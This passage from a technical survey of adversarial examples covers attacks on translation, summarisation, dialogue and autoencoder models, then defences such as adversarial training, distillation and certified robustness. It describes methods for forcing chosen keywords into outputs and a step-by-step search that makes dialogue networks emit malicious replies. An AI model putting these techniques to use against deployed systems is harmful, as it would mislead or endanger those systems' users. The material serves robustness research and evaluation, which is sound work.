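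Transfer required larger perturbations than their summary of it suggests. They gave the altered photographs to a second system, Show-Attend-and-Tell, and compared its captions with the targets using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The score on single words reached 0.534. That is fairly close to the best one could hope for, since the two systems' captions for the same unaltered photograph scored 0.649 against each other. But it took perturbations of size 21.8, about ten times the usual.

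### Optimising over real words

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) applied the keyword loss to text, where the attacker can no longer make tiny changes. They attacked a system that writes one-line summaries of news sentences and another that translates English into German. The obvious method, optimising the word embeddings freely and then replacing each with the nearest real word, failed on all 100 sentences they tried with keyword targets. The optimised embeddings lay in empty regions of the embedding space, and the nearest words were too far away to have the same effect.

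Seq2Sick solves this problem instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+\delta_i\in W$$

Here $L$ is the attack loss, $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $\delta_i$ is the change to it, and $W$ is the set of embeddings of real words. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the embedding at every position back to that of a real word. The last penalty keeps the embeddings near those of real words, so this move is short.

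The middle penalty, called group lasso, limits how many words change. It penalizes the length of each word's change, unsquared, so its pull toward zero stays just as strong as the change shrinks, and most changes reach zero. A squared penalty pulls only weakly on small changes, so nearly every word ends up slightly altered and then jumps to a different word.

| Task and goal | Success | Words changed | Average input length |
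|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Gigaword), no overlap | 86.0% | 2.17 | 30.1 |
| Summaries, one keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 30.1 |
| Summaries, two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 30.1 |
| Summaries, three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 30.1 |
| Translation, no overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Translation, one keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| Translation, two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Translation, three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 11.5 |

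The printed examples make these rates much less impressive. To get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation, the attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air", which should be translated with the word "Hund" anyway. To get "police arrest" into a summary, it changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", so a summary that mentioned police and an arrest was reflecting the new input.

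The no-overlap goal also allows the two outputs to share words, as long as the words are at different positions. One summary therefore counted as a success even though both it and the original ended in "the world".

Cheng and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier to check whether 500 altered sentences had kept their meaning, and found that the sentiment changed in only 2.2%. But sentences about different subjects can have the same sentiment, so this test can miss changes in meaning. The two-keyword sentences were much less natural than the originals as measured by a language model, with a perplexity (how hard the text is to predict) of 352 against 102.

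They concluded that models with text as input and output are more robust than image classifiers, because a reader notices any changed word and some sentences are practically impossible to produce. The examples support the first half of this better than the success rates do.

### Typing errors in translation

Letter edits avoid much of this trouble, because a person can usually still work out what the writer meant. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled the input at random, or replaced words with real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, without using optimisation. The table gives BLEU scores for translating German into English, on a scale from 0 to 100.

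| System | Clean text | Two letters swapped per word | One wrong key per word | Letters fully scrambled | Real human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

All three systems read letters or pieces of words, which researchers had hoped would help with unfamiliar spellings. But the noise was heavy, with swaps in every word of four letters or more and real errors replacing about 40% of the words, far more than an ordinary writer gets wrong. One German speaker easily translated a paragraph with scrambled letters inside the words, but this was a single test. On text with real errors, Google's spelling checker raised Google Translate's score for German from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and slightly lowered its score for Czech.

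Training on one type of noise helped mainly with that type. A charCNN trained on a mixture of scrambling, wrong keys and real errors scored about 30 BLEU or more on all of them in German, but lost 3.5 points on clean text. Networks trained only on artificial noise still did badly on real errors, about a third of which were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut". In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), however, a system trained on a mixture of four types of artificial noise regained between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real errors.

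Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested how much more damage an attacker could do with access to the model's weights. They ranked letter edits by HotFlip's gradient estimate. When the goal was just a bad translation, the gradient hardly mattered, because the system was so fragile that almost any edit in every word ruined the output. One chosen insertion per word cut the German system's BLEU to 3.91, compared with 4.31 for one random insertion. Random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones.

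They therefore set more specific goals. Their example of why this matters was a Facebook translation in 2017 that turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" and led to a wrongful arrest. To remove a word from the translation, the attacker raises the loss for that word alone. To put another in its place, she lowers the loss for the new word. An attack succeeds if the rest of the sentence survives, which Ebrahimi and colleagues measured by comparing the result with a perfect version $T_p$, the original translation $T$ with only that word changed:

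$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

A larger $\alpha$ requires a cleaner attack. Removing a word from the translation of a German sentence took an average of 1.9 letter edits with the gradient and 6.5 without it. Using the gradient also reduced the number of queries to about a quarter.

Replacing a word in the translation was much harder. Most attacks aimed for the network's second choice at that position, and the success rate fell more than tenfold when they aimed for its hundredth. In one example, misspelling "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the translation of a man's profession from "therapist" to "psychopath". Even before the attack, the system had mistranslated the man's other profession, violin maker, as "wizard maker".

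Training on edits chosen using gradients raised the German score under that attack from 5.50 to 26.51 without any loss on clean text. On fully scrambled words, which this training had not included, the score rose only from 4.20 to 7.75.

### When a worse output counts as an error

If an attacker changes "he's very friendly" to its opposite, a good translator should change its output too. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this into a test. Let $s_{src}$ be the similarity between the original and altered inputs, from 0 to 1. Let $s(y, y_M)$ be the similarity between the correct translation $y$ and the model's translation of the original, and $s(y,\hat y_M)$ the same for the altered input. The relative damage to the output is

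$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s(y,y_M) - s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

or zero if the output got no worse. The attack succeeds if $s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$, which means that the output lost more than the input did. If the altered input is 0.80 similar to the original and the translation's score drops from 0.60 to 0.45, the damage is 0.25 and the sum is 1.05, a narrow success. At an input similarity of 0.70 the same drop would be a failure.

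They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short runs of letters. On altered French sentences, chrF correlated better with human ratings than BLEU did (0.59 against 0.42). They then used the gradient to choose replacements for three words in each sentence, under three different rules. These are the results for French to English with word-level systems, where a sum above 100 counts as success.

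| Allowed replacements | Input similarity (LSTM) | Output damage (LSTM) | Sum (LSTM) | Sum (Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Ten nearest embeddings | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| Swapped letters | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 | 108.8 |

Unrestricted word replacement did the most damage to the output but damaged the input just as much. Only letter swaps consistently damaged the output more than the input across languages and systems. Part of that advantage comes from the similarity measure, chrF, which rates "Puorquoi" as close to "Pourquoi" but gives a true synonym a low score. Michel and colleagues acknowledged this problem and found that another measure, METEOR, favoured near-neighbour replacements over letter swaps in Czech and German.

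For keyword attacks, they suggested also checking that the altered input does not contain the keyword's translation. The "dog" example from Seq2Sick fails this check.

They also found that nearby words did more damage to Transformers, the newer design without recurrence, than to LSTMs. Cheng and colleagues, who tried to insert a keyword rather than cause general damage, had found the opposite, with a success rate 17% lower against a Transformer. Because the goals differed, both results could be right, and neither supports a general ranking of the two designs. The test works with any method of finding inputs, including reinforcement learning. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used that method to look for inputs that lower a chosen quality score while keeping their meaning.

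### Searching for inputs that produce insults

In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) wrote a list of 1,000 malicious replies and searched for inputs that would make a dialogue network produce them. They dropped the requirement that the input resemble any other text, because some replies are unacceptable whatever the user has typed, such as a technical support program telling a user "i will kill you".

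They trained recurrent networks on three collections: support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, polite telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles. They first optimised the input embeddings without requiring them to match real words. This made the Ubuntu network produce 7.2% of the malicious replies and 95% of a control list of 500 ordinary replies. A second version pushed the inputs towards real words, but once the inputs were rounded to actual words, the network produced no replies from either list.

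Their working method, gibbs-enum, uses real words throughout:

1. Start with a random input.
2. Go to the first position and compute the gradient of the target reply's probability with respect to the word there.
3. Take the 100 words that the gradient ranks highest, run the network with each, and keep the best.
4. Do the same at every other position, then start again from the first.
5. Stop when a full pass brings no improvement, or after 50 passes.

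They ran this from ten random starts for each target. As a check, they also searched for inputs that produce the ordinary replies, since they knew such inputs existed. The search found 82.8% of these inputs on the Ubuntu network with attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh each input word separately. So an input may exist even when the search finds none.

He and Glass counted a "hit" in several ways. Under greedy decoding, where the network chooses its most probable word at every step, a hit meant that the network produced the target. Under sampling, where it draws words at random according to their probabilities, a hit meant that the target's average probability per word was at least that of the real replies in the test data. A stricter version required every word of the target to meet this threshold. They could also require the input to be as probable as ordinary text, according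 to a language model. The table gives the share of targets on the malicious list that they hit on networks with attention.

| Training data | Greedy | Sampling, average word | Sampling, every word | Average word, natural input | Every word, natural input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 16.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 29.4% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

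The sampling figures don't mean that users would often see these replies. The Ubuntu threshold is about 2% per word, so a four-word reply that only just meets it would come up about three times in a billion draws, counting the end marker as a fifth word. A specific polite reply of the same length and average probability per word would be just as rare, because there are so many possible replies. He and Glass showed that the networks don't give the malicious replies lower probabilities than normal ones.

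More than 70% of the malicious replies that passed the strictest test on the Ubuntu network never occurred in its training data. Ubuntu users talk about killing processes, so the network had learned "kill" as a common word and combined it with "i will" and "you". He and Glass concluded that networks are trained on what to say but not on what to avoid. The attack had limits, however, and never hit any of 500 random strings of common words. Researchers later used similar searches against large language models.

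### Making an autoencoder rebuild the wrong picture

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from $z$. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distributions they define. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve, so that decoding randomly drawn codes can generate new images.

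Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, explained why anyone would attack one. Suppose two people save bandwidth by sending latent codes in place of pictures. An attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender encodes it and sends the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different picture, such as a request for money. Kos and colleagues gave three ways to build the altered image $x^{*}$ from a source image, given a target image $x_t$ or a target class:

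- **Classifier attack.** Train a new classifier on the latent codes and use any ordinary attack to make it assign the target class.
- **Output attack.** Run $x^{*}$ through the encoder and decoder and minimise the difference between its reconstruction and the reconstruction of $x_t$. The training loss of the autoencoder can serve for this, with the target's reconstruction in place of the original image.
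- **Latent attack.** Compute the target's code $z_t$ once, and make the code of $x^{*}$ match it. The search never has to run the decoder.

They tried these on variational autoencoders and on VAE-GANs, which add a network that classifies the output as real or fake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that the attacks succeeded on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. The classifier attack produced the poorest images. The added classifier sometimes assigned high confidence to codes unlike any in the training data, as image classifiers do with fooling images, and the decoder could not turn those codes into plausible images.

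Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had independently tried two of these methods and reported a less successful outcome. Attacking the output directly only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues found what seems to be the same attack very successful and could not account for the difference, because the earlier description leaves out the set-up. Tabacof and colleagues therefore attacked the code:

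$$\min_d\; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|d\| \quad\text{with}\quad z_a = \text{encoder}(x+d)$$

Here $d$ is the change to the image, and $C$ sets how heavily the search penalises that change. For variational autoencoders, $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

A reconstruction can be partly wrong, so there is no single point at which the attack succeeds. Tabacof and colleagues tested 25 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and autoencoder, using 100 values of $C$ for every pair. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier had almost no effect on the reconstruction. As the change grew, the reconstruction moved towards the target at a nearly steady rate until the two codes matched. After some manual tuning, they found images that still resembled the original but produced a reconstruction close to the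 target. Autoencoders for digits resisted the attack much better than those for house numbers, and variational autoencoders resisted it slightly better than ordinary ones.

They then ran the same comparison on classifiers and found that the gap arises partly because classifiers output probabilities. The probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly as the image changed, but its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rose steadily, much as the reconstruction had. As the logit rises from −6 to 6, the probability goes from 0.2% to 99.8%, and most of that increase, from 5% to 95%, happens in the middle half of the range. The classifier's answer changes within that middle half, while an autoencoder's output has no such threshold.

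*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes a later variant, which assumes the attacker can alter the latent code directly instead of the image. The attack searches for a small change to the code that ruins the decoder's output. Attacks on an autoencoder's encoder or decoder also matter for defenders, because some defences pass every image through a generative model to remove perturbations before classifying it.

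## 2014 to 2026: defences, and what they showed about the causes

The obvious defence is to train a network on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tried it in 2013, but every example took a slow L-BFGS search, so they could not experiment much. The fast gradient sign method made the examples cheap, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train networks with this loss:

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

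The first term is the ordinary loss on a training image. The second is the loss on a copy altered to fool the network with its current weights. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two terms counted equally.

On MNIST with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, this adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size did almost nothing, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training also cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% in a larger network. But when an adversarial example did fool the trained network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

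A linear classifier shows what the training does. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the worst change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel moves the score by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ in the wrong direction, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^{T}x + b)}\big)$$

(The paper's printed version also multiplies the first term by $y$, which would reverse its sign for one of the two classes.) The formula resembles weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, except that its penalty fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin, while ordinary weight decay never fades. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied ordinary weight decay to a maxout network at a hundredth of the strength, the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its training data.

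The 17.9% came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also trained networks on a one-step attack, but then attacked them with many small steps. When $\epsilon$ was large, the networks had no resistance to this stronger attack, and they also did badly on clean images. The one-step attack produces a narrow set of examples, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust. When $\epsilon$ was small, one step found nearly the same examples as many steps, so one-step training was reasonable.

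Tests that use only the one-step attack can give absurd results. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.7, even though an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tried a different kind of training in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Distillation was originally a way to shrink networks, in which a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one assigns. Their version, defensive distillation, keeps both networks the same size. It depends on a softmax with an extra number $T$, called the temperature:

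$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. A high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
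4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

If the first network gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the second learns that the image resembles both digits. Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the second network's output change more gradually around each image, leaving an attacker smaller gradients to exploit. In early tests on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of their saliency-map attack from 91% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

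That report is dated 19 July 2016. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. A network that would normally give scores of 2, 1 and 0 has to give 200, 100 and 0 to produce the same probabilities at a temperature of 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, those scores give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the third about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. In their copies of the networks, distillation raised the average total size of the scores from 5.8 to 482.

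Carlini and Wagner fixed the saliency-map attack by dividing the scores by $T$ before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, the attack reached its chosen class on 96.4% of digits against a distilled network, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. It succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, but they warned that the comparison was not fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

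*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* added two more ways to break the defence. The first uses the margin loss described earlier, which is computed directly from the scores, so the vanishing softmax gradient doesn't affect it. This attack succeeded every time, and the size of the change it needed on MNIST had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05) across temperatures from 1 to 100. The second needs no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner made examples that an ordinary network misclassified with a wide margin and gave them to the distilled network. When the margin was wide enough, all of them fooled the distilled network too.

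Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 change needed to make the network choose a random target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a change of 0.60 still averages less than three brightness levels per pixel value, so a person would hardly notice it.

### Training against a stronger attack

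Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network would have to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Goodfellow's training fits the formula, using a single step as a rough approximation of the inner maximum.

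They replaced that step with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack with a random start. For each batch of training images, the computer runs the attack, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. This update ignores how the best attack shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

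The method depends on how good the attack is. To test the attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different images, but the final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and that a network that resisted this attack would therefore resist all such attacks.

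The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with the Carlini and Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

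The improvement is very large, since an ordinary network of the same design fell to 6.4% accuracy on MNIST under the one-step attack alone. However, adversarial training with seven attack steps per image, as on CIFAR-10, takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where ordinary training reached 95.2%.

Robust training also needs bigger networks than ordinary training. The network has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, not just the images themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

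Mądry and colleagues described the formula as a guarantee, and it would be one if the inner maximum were computed exactly. Gradient descent finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so the accuracies in the table are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. On MNIST, the measured accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% as they added steps and random starts.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Training against a strong attack was slow, so many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

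The defences hid their gradients in three ways, often without their designers intending it. Some contained a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with the ten digits 1111110000, and a tiny change in brightness usually leaves all ten unchanged. The attacker runs the real network forwards but, on the way back, substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence is a filter $g$ that cleans the image before the classifier $f$ sees it, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so she can pretend on the way back that the filter isn't there:

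$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\;\text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

Other defences made random changes to the image or the network, so that a gradient computed on one run was misleading on the next. Attackers can defeat these by averaging the gradient over many random draws, the technique used to make the 3D-printed turtle. A third group ran the image through a long optimisation loop, which made gradients vanish or explode. Attackers can approximate the loop in the same way as the filter, or search over a new variable that produces only images the loop leaves unchanged.

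| Defence | Data | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

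In the second row, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network weaker than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples. The paper that introduced random resizing had called a stronger attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging over random draws was enough to break the defence.

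Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a hidden gradient. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker without the weights may do better than one who has them. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Permitting a larger change may not raise the success rate, or the rate may stay below 100% even when the attacker can change anything. If a test shows any of these symptoms, the attack is probably failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2013.

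### Designing the attack to fit the defence

After 2018, researchers expected every new defence to face an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of that defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offered a checklist of common mistakes but warned that following it blindly would probably do harm. It also reported that Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than attacking them.

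Researchers quickly took up the practice of testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the results barely improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks on them. The new attacks got past all thirteen using only known techniques.

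One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can activate a different set of units and make the loss jump. The gradient at a single point therefore doesn't show how the loss changes over a wider area. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average gradient around each point, using 20,000 random changes to the image per step. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

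Another defence added noise to each input and flagged those whose scores shifted unusually. Standard attacks do produce such inputs. Attacks that seek the smallest change stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the answer, while projected gradient descent continues until the network is abnormally confident. So Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the examples.

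Some faults were details that no formula would reveal. One classifier that relied on random draws misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given attempt, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. In another case, the designers' own version of projected gradient descent left out the sign function, which made the attack far too weak.

Not every defence failed completely. A set of adversarially trained detectors, used together as a classifier, fell from 55% to 37% accuracy under attack, which is well above zero but below ordinary adversarial training.

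Tramèr and colleagues concluded that someone has to design the attack by hand for each defence. They argued that for any fixed attack, including their own, a person can build a defence that stops it without being robust, and they asked others not to copy their attacks as templates.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced an automatic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs two versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, a search for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The test has no settings to choose, so a bad choice of settings can't weaken it. Tramèr and colleagues compared the results on four defences that both teams had attacked. Their hand-designed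 attacks completely broke two defences that AutoAttack broke only partly. AutoAttack is much better suited to ranking conventional networks than to testing defences with unusual parts, and it can't be applied directly to detectors.

### A guarantee from random noise

However good an attack is, its failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a proof for networks large enough for ImageNet. Others had already suggested the method, with weaker guarantees. It takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

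$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ returns class A for a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. How large can $\delta$ be before A might lose its majority?

Only $p$ is known about $f$, so $f$ has to be treated as the worst classifier consistent with $p$. That classifier assigns A to a region that holds a share $p$ of the noise around $x$ but as little as possible of the noise around $x+\delta$. The region therefore consists of the points where the density of the noise around $x$ is highest relative to the density of the noise around $x+\delta$. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, so the worst region is everything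 behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

The problem now has only one dimension. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. To hold a share $p$ of the noise, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ beyond $x$. After the attacker moves the centre a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ towards it, the share of A is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

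This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and that distance is the certified radius. With several classes, where $p_A$ is the share of the leading class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, it becomes

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

If the noise has a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and the classifier returns "panda" for 90% of the noisy copies, no change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the answer, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If an attacker makes a change with an L2 norm of 0.3, the classifier still returns "panda" for at least 75% of the noisy copies.

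Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "panda", one can be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius requires more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the image harder to classify, as the ImageNet results show.

| L2 radius | Images certified and correct | Correct on clean images |
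|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small for a photograph. Changing every value by one brightness level in a 224 by 224 pixel picture with three colour channels has an L2 length of 1.52, which is more than the guarantee for 49% of images covers. But Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$ than these probabilities.

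### A guarantee for every choice of synonyms

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so in 2019 two teams adapted interval bounds to text instead. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word of a text with any of its near neighbours, using lists based on those from the genetic attack of 2018. A typical IMDB review then has about $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to check.

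They computed limits that cover all the versions at once. Suppose the attacker may replace "good" in a review with "fine" or "great", and each embedding has two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number | Output of a unit that computes 2 × first − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The first number lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6, so the unit's output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6. The upper limit is a little too high, because no word combines 0.9 with 0.2. Each later layer's limits are calculated from those of the layer before, up to the final score. If even the lower limit on that score is on the correct side, no combination of replacements can change the answer.

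The slack grows from layer to layer, so limits computed for an ordinary network are usually too loose to be useful. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the worst-case loss computed from the limits small. They also let the network adjust the embeddings so that near neighbours fitted tightly into a box. The table gives accuracy on texts with adversarially chosen replacements.

| Training | IMDB reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another |
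|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35% | 71% |
| With interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

On the second task, adding altered texts did nearly as well. The attacker could change only one short sentence there, so random examples covered a much larger share of the possible changes.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who can make only a few changes, such as three typing errors. They enclosed the embeddings of all the texts this attacker could produce in a shape whose corners are the single errors, with each error's effect on the embeddings tripled. Every text with up to three errors lies inside this shape, because the combined effect of three changes is the average of the three tripled effects. The shape is tighter than a box around all the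 possible embeddings, which would include texts with every letter changed.

An attacker who can hit neighbouring keys up to three times can choose from 2,951 versions of the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times". Once the first layer has processed the corners, computing bounds that cover all these versions takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Huang and colleagues used shallow networks, which keep the bounds tight.

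Depth has remained the obstacle to certifying networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds became too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. All these guarantees cover only the replacements on the list, not paraphrases or added sentences. If a listed "synonym" reverses the meaning, the network is certified to give the wrong answer.

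### Useful patterns that people do not see

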